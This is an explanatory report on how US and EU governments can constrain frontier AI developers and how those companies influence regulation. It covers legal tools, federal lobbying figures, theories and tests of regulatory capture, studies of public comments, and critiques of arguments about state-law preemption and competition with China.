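# Government power over frontier AI and the influence of technology companies on its regulation

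## The parties, the legal tools and the problem of proving influence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train these models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments in the United States and Europe have started to write rules for frontier developers. The developers and their investors work hard to shape the rules, and critics accuse them of writing the rules for themselves.

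By early December 2026 the US Congress had passed no statute on the safety of frontier models. In September the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as safety audits. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, want binding rules, and some Republicans have made their own proposals to slow AI development.

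### Companies, governments and investors

The six companies that signed the accord are in different businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI started as AI laboratories. Google and Meta also train frontier models, but they are established platforms whose search, advertising and social networks drew regulators' attention well before chatbots did. Nvidia sells the chips that the others need. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, groups all six with Microsoft, Amazon and Apple under the name "Big AI". The label is useful to critics of the industry, but it obscures differences in the companies' political interests. For example, a chipmaker profits from selling to Chinese laboratories, while an American developer may prefer that its Chinese rivals not get the chips.

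Government power is spread across Congress, the White House and federal agencies. Congress makes federal law. The White House can issue executive orders, which instruct federal agencies and need no vote in Congress, though the next president can cancel them. Agencies such as the Department of Commerce turn broad statutes into detailed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft, invites public comments and must consider them before it settles the final text.

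States pass their own laws, which gives companies a reason to lobby Congress, because Congress can override state law. This is called preemption. A milder version, floor preemption, overrides only state rules that are weaker than the federal standard and leaves stricter ones in force. In Europe the main actor is the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, which proposes EU laws and enforces competition law and the parts of the EU AI Act that cover general-purpose models.

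The parties also include investors. These are venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, technology companies with stakes in developers (Microsoft in OpenAI, Amazon and Google in Anthropic), and everyone who owns shares in a listed technology company, often through a pension fund. Investors can spend money on politics like anyone else. They can also put pressure on a president by selling their shares, because presidents watch the stock market.

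### Seven legal tools

A government that wants to constrain a developer has these to choose from:

- A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds everyone it covers until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down.
- A licence is government permission that a company must hold before it does something, such as releasing a model. Where companies in practice need approval for a release although no law requires it, the system amounts to de facto licensing.
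- An export control requires government permission to transfer sensitive goods or technology to foreign countries or persons.
- A procurement ban stops government bodies, and sometimes their contractors, from buying a company's products.
- An antitrust order makes a company stop or undo conduct that harms competition. Interim measures are temporary orders that a competition authority imposes before its investigation ends.
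- Liability lets people sue a company for harm that it has caused them.
- A voluntary agreement is a promise that a company makes to a government, usually with no legal penalty for breaking it.

A legal tool constrains nobody until officials use it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives the example of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era rule on exports of advanced AI chips and models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping and adapting other controls on advanced chips. According to the paper, the more basic difficulty lies inside the companies, where managers decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

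Most of the tools apply late in the sequence from building a model to releasing and using it. A lawsuit requires a harm, and a procurement ban requires a product that the government might have bought. Rules on releasing and using models are therefore quite different from rules on building them, and a rule that covers only release doesn't apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use. Chip export controls do affect building, because training requires chips, but only for developers abroad.

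The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) compares several bills before Congress that would go further. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push, deals with systems already running. It would require companies to be able to shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

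Companies care which stage of AI development and use a rule covers. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for companies that develop general-purpose models. Some interviewees reported that companies had pressed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the general-purpose models themselves. One described attempts to shift duties from developers to deployers, the businesses that build products on top of the models. A law shaped by such pressure could look strict without imposing duties on frontier developers.

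### Four channels of influence

Lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence their decisions, and US law requires companies to disclose part of it each quarter. Election spending aims to influence who holds office. It goes mainly through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Personal access leaves fewer records. It includes private meetings, dinners, friendships and the "revolving door" through which people move between government and company jobs. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft, and that Microsoft was afterwards the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This is decent evidence of access, but it doesn't show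 whether that access changed policy.

A company or investor has structural power when officials fear the economic effects of harming it, whether or not it lobbies them. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, distinguishes this from "instrumental" power, the capacity of business for political engagement, and illustrates it with Chile. When President Michelle Bachelet proposed a large tax reform in 2014, business owners warned that investment would stop and unemployment would rise, and the government gave way on core parts of the bill. Fairfield adds that officials must believe such warnings. If they do not expect investment to fall, structural power is weak or irrelevant.

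The dependence is also mutual. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper, 2016) observes that large banks need access to markets that states regulate, so a state can threaten them as well as fear them. An AI company that earns much of its revenue in the United States or the EU is in a similar position.

In practice the channels overlap. Fairfield points out that lobbying and media campaigns can make officials worry about investment when they had not worried before. An official who says "we cannot afford to hurt this industry" may be responding to the economy or to recent lobbying. *How does business power operate?* treats the difficulty of telling these apart as a core concern of research on the subject.

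### From Stigler's theory to a test for capture

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence makes policy serve the regulated companies at the public's expense. People usually trace the idea to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never used the phrase. Stigler claimed that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He treated rules that hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions. In his account, an industry can want four things from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that suppress substitutes or support complementary products, and price-fixing. Control over entry is often worth more than cash, because newcomers would claim a share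 of any subsidy.

Stigler's worked example was trucking. In the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Stigler found that the limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways carried freight over long distances (and so competed less with trucks), and where the roads were good. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway, a distinction with no obvious benefit to the roads. The three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Two of the three reflected farmers' interests and the state of the highways, so even Stigler's main example shows several interests shaping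 regulation at once. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

The bigger trouble is the method, which infers the purpose of a law from who gains by it. Every regulation shifts income from someone to someone else, so anybody who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask for much more from a person who alleges capture:

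- an account of the public interest that critics could in principle show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Evidence of motive or benefit is not enough to prove capture, since a policy can favour an industry through coincidence, error or bureaucratic drift, or as a by-product of serving the public. Carpenter and Moss concede that such a high standard of proof may miss some real capture, but they think seeing capture where there is none is the more common mistake.

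For AI, Wei and colleagues reduce the test for capture to two parts: a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, and a mechanism through which industry influence on policymakers produced it. This excludes bad policies that no company sought and good policies that companies did seek.

The first part is hard to apply. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one could infer the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed. That helps with banks or medicines, but much less with frontier AI, where the dispute is often about a statute that Congress has not passed.

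Stigler worried about incumbents who obtain strict rules to keep newcomers out, and many people in AI debates still use "capture" to mean only this. Carpenter and Moss describe the opposite, "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they list federal preemption of state law as one of its tools. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared the corrosive kind. Only three mentioned companies using AI rules against competitors, and one of these doubted that legal barriers to entry add anything when a single training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, likewise finds that large technology firms have more often exploited existing rules than sought new ones to shut out rivals. It adds that doctors, lawyers, universities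 and media companies could also capture a regulator.

How people define capture affects what they recommend. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape any statute meant to constrain them, and concludes that lawmakers should mostly rely on general law, such as liability for harm and the law of fraud. If the likelier danger is corrosive capture, in which companies weaken regulation, relying on general law may give them what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss also argue that a "weakly" captured rule still does more good than no rule, and that only "strong" capture justifies scrapping it.

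Most of the people interviewed in early 2024 thought that US policy on general-purpose AI did not reflect capture, though many worried about the amount of industry influence. Two years later, Birhane and colleagues called the situation an emergency. They sorted 100 news articles by 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. This count is evidence about mechanisms, the second half of the test, but not about the outcome, and they say they did not set out to measure how far capture occurs.

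### Why a policy that companies like proves little

Carpenter argues, and Tran and colleagues repeat, that a government can adopt exactly the policy an industry asked for without having been captured. The officials may have agreed with the industry all along. AP reports that Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and as a driver of the stock market, and a president with those views might oppose strict rules without being lobbied. Or the companies may have been divided, in which case some would have got what they wanted whatever the government did.

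Voters can matter more than either. In an AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and a politician who votes for regulation after reading that has an obvious electoral motive. In Chile, according to Fairfield, mass student protests broke business's long-standing hold over tax policy and put the reform on the agenda. Business won its concessions later, when there were no protests.

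A government may also go easy on its AI companies because it fears a rival state such as China, and this motive is hard to separate from the companies' influence. Wei and colleagues' interviewees reported that companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make their country lose the race with China, so the companies may be partly responsible for that fear.

It is just as easy to underestimate a company's influence. A company that loses in public may still have secured a much weaker rule than it would otherwise have faced, and one that never lobbied may have got the policy it wanted anyway. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) starts from the observation that researchers know little about how often groups reach their goals without actively lobbying.

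Political scientists have three broad ways of measuring influence, and Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, finds shortcomings in each. They can trace a decision step by step, though the decisive conversation may have left no record. They can ask participants who was influential, and participants may flatter themselves or their friends. Or they can compare the outcome with what each group wanted, which runs straight into the problem of coincidence. A sensible inquiry borrows from all of them, and for rules on AI it comes down to four questions:

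1. What did the companies want, and did they agree with one another?
2. What did the government do?
3. What else could explain the outcome?
4. Did any developer change its conduct?

Public statements are a poor guide to what companies want. Wei and colleagues note that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and that some accusations of capture come from companies that benefit from making them. A developer that asks for rules, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have, is as much an interested party as one that opposes them.

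Government action has to be judged by the operative text and its enforcement, because speeches, drafts and signing ceremonies commit a government to little. Timing is usually the most useful evidence for weighing company influence against other explanations. It can show whether officials held a view before companies pressed it, and whether a clause changed after a particular intervention.

Companies' conduct is what accounts of lobbying most often leave out. A rule might lead a developer to delay a release, run tests it would have skipped or give up a foreign market. If the developer does none of these things, the rule may have changed nothing. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which spares them new costs and makes competitors meet the same standard. Full compliance with such a law is weak evidence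 of the government's power. A company may also change its conduct because it expects an order, and a search of the statutes would miss that.

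## What AI companies spend on lobbying and what studies say it achieves

Lobbying is the best-documented channel of influence, and the established platforms account for most of the spending on it that companies report in Washington. In 2025 Meta spent more than $26 million, Amazon more than $17 million and Google more than $13 million, according to Business Standard's *Silicon Valley pours out lobbying, cash & flattery to win over Trump* (2026). The biggest technology and AI companies together spent $109 million, passing $100 million for the first time. Anthropic spent $3.1 million.

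### Federal spending by company

The AI laboratories started lobbying late. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In 2025, Anthropic, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each spent $1 million in a quarter for the first time, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI reduced their lobbying spending at the end of that year, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

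The pause was short. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.6 million, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that by the end of June Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025. Over the half-year Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

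Federal lobbying spending, in millions of dollars:

| Company | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Most of these figures come from Axios. The figures for Amazon and Nvidia in the last column come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and Microsoft's figure for early 2026 is calculated from the 13% rise that The Next Web reported for the next quarter. Nvidia's figure for early 2026 comes from *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) by Issue One, an advocacy group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

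Anthropic and OpenAI's share of the seven companies' lobbying spending rose from about 10% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta still spent nearly twice as much as the two combined. The eight largest US defence contractors together spent $19.7 million that quarter, slightly less than the seven companies.

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record. Apple also reported a record, $3.1 million, but its lobbying also covered tariffs, app stores and intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

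The growth is concentrated in a few companies. Issue One tracks 11 large technology companies and their trade associations. Its report *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts their combined spending at $41.8 million for the first half of 2026, only 10% more than a year before. Anthropic's spending rose by about $2.25 million over the same period, an amount equal to three-fifths of the whole group's increase.

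Issue One also counted the lobbyists working for Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. There were 307 in the first quarter of 2026 and 324 in the second, or about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet's count rose by 23, from 88 to 111, while the total rose by 17. Of the 324, 31 work for outside firms and represent at least two of the six companies.

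### What the reports count and leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a company to report its total lobbying spending each quarter, along with the issues its lobbyists raised and the government bodies they contacted. It doesn't have to divide the total among the issues or say which side of a bill it took. The $6 million Meta reported for the second quarter of 2026 covered child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, and the report doesn't show how much of it concerned AI.

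The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to pure AI lobbying, but much of that lobbying has little to do with safety rules. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's topics included child safety online, chip exports and a bill to make data centre developers bear the cost of their electricity. OpenAI's included copyright, safety oversight and security assessments of frontier models. OpenAI also sought antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

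The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, announced that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had spent $7.5 million in that quarter, but the three filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia uses a definition from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. That is a good reason not to compare Nvidia too closely with the others, but it doesn't explain why the three published figures add up to $1.7 million less than POGO's total. POGO calculates that the companies' combined spending rose 23% from the previous quarter, while the figures in the filings give a rise of about 31%.

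Another widely quoted figure for 2025 is the almost $130 million that lobbying firms earned from AI-related work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Its reporters searched disclosures for keywords and added up the fees that clients had paid to outside firms. The keywords included "big data" and "smart glasses" as well as "GPU" and "autonomous car", and a filing that mentioned AI among several issues counted in full, so the figure overstates outside firms' AI work. It also leaves out the reports that companies file for themselves, so it understates total AI lobbying. It can't simply be added to the $109 million, because a company's own total normally includes what it pays to outside firms.

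Not all of these clients want what AI companies want, either. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

Federal lobbying reports miss a great deal of influence. Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, points out that the totals exclude lobbying in the states and gives an example from Illinois. OpenAI supported a bill there to shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic backed a different bill, which would make developers publish safety plans and set up a system for reporting incidents.

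Consultants who give strategic advice without contacting officials don't need to register. Forbes Tate, for instance, works on AI messaging for the defence company TurbineOne but isn't registered to lobby for it, so nobody has to disclose the fees. Lobbying totals also leave out election spending and money for think tanks and universities. By April 2026 technology interests had put more than $190 million into super PACs, over nine times what Issue One's group of companies spent on lobbying in the first quarter.

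Lobbying by chief executives is perhaps the biggest omission. The act counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, and few chief executives do. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia sit on a White House advisory council on AI, but this adds nothing to either company's lobbying total.

### Why spending does not measure influence

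Companies often spend most on lobbying when they are in trouble. Anthropic set a company record for lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026, while it was fighting the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, and another in the second quarter, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took its models offline. It is much more likely that the government's hostility led to the spending than that the lobbying harmed Anthropic, and the lobbying may still have softened the outcome. But a comparison of spending with results over those six months would make the lobbying look harmful.

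The effect of lobbying is also hard to isolate when policy goes the industry's way. Bloomberg Government lists several Trump administration decisions that favour the industry, including the removal of Biden-era safety restrictions and the approval of advanced chip sales to China. Issue One alleges that access "bought protection", and cites a White House intervention that spared Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing planned for July 2026. But a president who is already friendly to the industry also attracts lobbyists, because they expect him to listen. To credit the lobbying, one would have to know what the White House would have done without it.

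Issue One also accuses Meta of working behind the scenes to insert legal immunity for the industry into the Kids Online Safety Act. This allegation is easier to test because it concerns one company and one clause. An investigator could find out who drafted the clause and whether it stayed in the bill.

People in the lobbying business have an interest in saying that it works. Mitch Glazier, who runs the recording industry's association, describes "a grand evolution" in the administration's view of copyright during 2025 and credits his side's lobbying. He may be right, but his members pay for that lobbying. Critics of the AI industry also overstate their case. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. Anthropic's support for the Illinois safety bill is a counterexample, whatever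 its motives were.

The sums are also small relative to what the companies have at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking valuations of up to $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and a single federal decision can take their products off the market. If a few million dollars reliably bought policy, they would probably spend far more. Either money buys less than critics fear, or the decisive influence comes from things that cost little, such as personal access and officials' worries about the economy.

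### What experts and news reports pick up

Researchers have mostly studied those other channels by asking insiders or reading the press. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, one of them with a group. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, and the rest were with researchers, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI and what was missing.

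Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and remedies officials consider, came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel. A company can do this by holding workshops on the risks of AI, or by publishing its own safety policy that lawmakers later treat as the model for regulation. It can also steer the debate toward technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military will always know better.

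Advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, came second with 13 interviews, ahead of influence over academic research (10), control of information (9), and influence through the media and through the high status of technology executives (7 each). As an example of control of information, interviewees said that OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were already important.

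These counts show how many interviewees thought a channel mattered, but don't measure how far it moved policy. The table of mechanisms may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random, and the interviews took place before 2025. Few interviewees mentioned donations, and more would surely do so now. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting is not always harmful, since a voluntary safety policy can be good. Their interviewees could not specify how well public relations campaigns worked.

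Birhane and colleagues drew up their list of mechanisms from academic literature, advocacy reports and media coverage. They tested the list on 25 news articles, then counted how often each mechanism appeared in 75 articles from Reuters. The articles date from around the time of the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, all held between 2023 and 2025.

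The two dominant categories were the shaping of public narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers breaches and contested readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The second category stretches the idea of capture considerably, since training a model on copyrighted books may break the law but does not in itself influence a regulator.

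The choice of events probably inflated the first category. Executives give speeches and interviews at summits, so reports about summits contain a lot of corporate narrative, while a private meeting with an official seldom makes the news. The press also tends to favour company sources. Birhane and colleagues cite a finding that 67% of quotations in New York Times coverage came from commercial technology companies and 6% from civil society. Their sample can therefore show that a tactic exists and that journalists notice it, but it can't be used to rank the tactics by importance.

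One of the researchers acknowledges in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, though the former "certainly seems to hint at the latter".

### What public comments contain, and whether they change rules

Some theorists of regulatory capture worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Only one of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed raised this as a problem in AI policy. Tran and colleagues tested a version of this concern on public comments to federal agencies. The lobbying statute does not treat such comments as lobbying contacts, so the spending reports are of little help here too.

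They found 40 federal proceedings, at 10 agencies, that concerned AI and led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. After removing mass-produced duplicates and very short comments, which came mostly from individuals, they had 2,664 left. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its output against comments marked up by hand.

Businesses cited less than almost everyone else. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mainly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators with information.

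That conclusion is fair within its limits, but the measure is less reliable for frontier developers. The "websites" category can include technical reports and company blog posts, where AI laboratories publish much of their research. "Business" covers every kind of firm, so the result isn't specific to companies that train models. A company's most valuable information may also be data that only it holds, so there is no source to cite.

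Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms may speak from experience while their associations make the legal case. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that the largest companies may have the most control over what associations decide. A study of only the comments companies file under their own names would miss any influence they have through associations.

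The team also expected businesses to promote their own research, as food companies have done in public health. Citing one's own work was common among all types of commenter, and 56% of commenters did it at least once. Just 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and nine universities, made more than half of these citations. The team writes in the paper's discussion that businesses referred most often to their own research, but the paper's figures contradict this. About 16% of the research works that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities. Businesses did stand out in that 64% of the citations to their own research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

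Tran and colleagues could not measure how the comments affected regulators' decisions, because many of the 40 proceedings have not produced a rule. The research they review on other fields does measure outcomes, with mixed results. Early studies found little sign that business comments had disproportionate influence on federal rules. Later studies, with more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced groups, especially businesses, have more effect on the final text.

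In the most recent study, Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that roughly two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love argues they do to make their rules easier to defend in court. Treating every citation as a sign of influence would therefore greatly overestimate commenters' influence.

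Love could find this out because agencies publish both a draft and a final rule. Legislatures also publish successive versions of a bill. Executive orders and voluntary accords usually appear only in their final form, so outsiders have to learn about earlier drafts from leaks and from what participants choose to disclose.

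## The arguments used in lobbying and the evidence for them

The same few arguments recur in letters to Congress, testimony on state bills and essays by chief executives. Opponents of regulation argue that complying with differing state laws costs too much, that new rules would help China and crush start-ups, and that existing law is enough. They also accuse the leading developers of asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competition. Nearly everyone who makes these arguments stands to gain from them. The arguments may still be right, but they vary a lot in quality.

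### State laws and the $600 billion estimate

A company that sells an AI product across the United States may face fifty sets of rules. It would then have to pay lawyers to help it comply, build different versions for different states and perhaps leave a state whose rules conflict with another's. These worries are reasonable, and powerful people and groups share them. S&P Global (2025) lists President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce as supporters of a moratorium on state AI rules. Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group, published a coalition letter that asked Congress to preempt state rules temporarily and called fragmented rules a threat to national security.

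The argument's main figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would gain the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Cheaper procurement accounts for $39 billion, and extra tax revenue from faster economic growth accounts for the other $561 billion, or about 94%. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the gain at $269 billion.

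| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra AI adoption due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Procurement savings | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra federal tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled because CCIA changed its forecast of AI's effect on the economy, not because it had learned anything new about the cost of state laws. In May it assumed AI would add the same $120 billion to output every year. In November it assumed the gain would grow over time, reaching $659 billion in 2035.

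The bigger problem is that CCIA credits preemption with all the growth expected from generative AI, as if state laws would otherwise reduce that growth to nothing. It compares the Congressional Budget Office's GDP forecast with "GDP with federal preemption", which is 1.5% higher by 2035. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects the same 1.5% gain from generative AI as a whole. In its text, CCIA makes the less extreme prediction that without preemption most of the benefits would arrive after the ten-year window, but it doesn't measure that effect either. If state laws reduced AI's gain by a tenth, preemption would bring in about $56 billion in tax, not $561 billion.

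CCIA calls its estimate conservative because it used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic impact. That forecast may well be conservative, but CCIA's assumption about state laws favors the case for preemption about as much as possible.

The procurement figure has a similar weakness. CCIA multiplies a 15% productivity gain by a 20% rise in adoption to get 3%, then applies this to $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services. This calculation is correct only if preemption leads another 20% of the whole workforce to use AI. If half the workforce already used AI and that share rose by a fifth, to 60%, the saving would be about $20 billion. CCIA gives no evidence for the 20%. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes, the savings rest on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

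Supporters of preemption also cite the number of bills. CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and expects each state to pass two or three AI laws a year, each conflicting with another state's law. But most of these bills have little to do with frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2025), an advocacy group, found that the state laws at risk from a moratorium also covered consumer protection, governments' own use of AI and children's safety online. A Texas law on how the state's agencies use AI is very unlikely to conflict with an Ohio law. CCIA's data also stop on July 10, 2025, before the governors of California and New York signed the two best-known state laws on frontier developers.

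Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a think tank, that a Colorado law would reduce employment in the state by 40,000 jobs and output by $7 billion. That law deals mainly with algorithmic discrimination, so the projection is weak evidence of the cost of making a frontier developer publish a safety plan.

The patchwork argument is strongest for products such as hiring software, which states may regulate in incompatible ways. It is weaker for frontier models, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and can often meet several states' reporting requirements by following the strictest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar distinction. He is open to preemption on deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but not on frontier models.

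If a patchwork of state laws is costly, that is a reason to have a single rule, but that rule could be strict. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum, would not fully solve the patchwork problem because stricter state laws would survive.

### Whether regulation would help China

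According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered a proposal to slow AI development by saying "whoever wins AI wins". A more careful version of this argument is that advanced AI brings military and economic power, and American rules slow only American developers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, writes that China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). If China stayed out, delay would give time to a rival whose models might be no safer.

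The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A duty to report incidents takes up staff time but barely delays training. A waiting period or a power to stop a training run does delay it, and the argument then depends on whether the delay is longer than the American lead. Sacks applies the argument more widely. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he warned in June 2026 that restricting access to the most advanced American models could undercut Trump's AI strategy.

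The leading developers have acted as if some delay were tolerable. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Both companies would lose a great deal if a Chinese laboratory overtook them, so these decisions are better evidence on this point than their essays, though they don't show that a year's delay would be safe.

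In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) entirely rejects what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. He argues that each power drops its safeguards because it fears the others, and concludes that national security calls for stronger regulation. His point about mutual fear is a good one, but it doesn't answer a government that expects its rival to drop safeguards even if it keeps its own.

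Companies that want regulation also cite competition with China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to protect the American lead with tighter export controls, which he says would give developers time to be careful. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. These measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia, by contrast, argues for selling to China.

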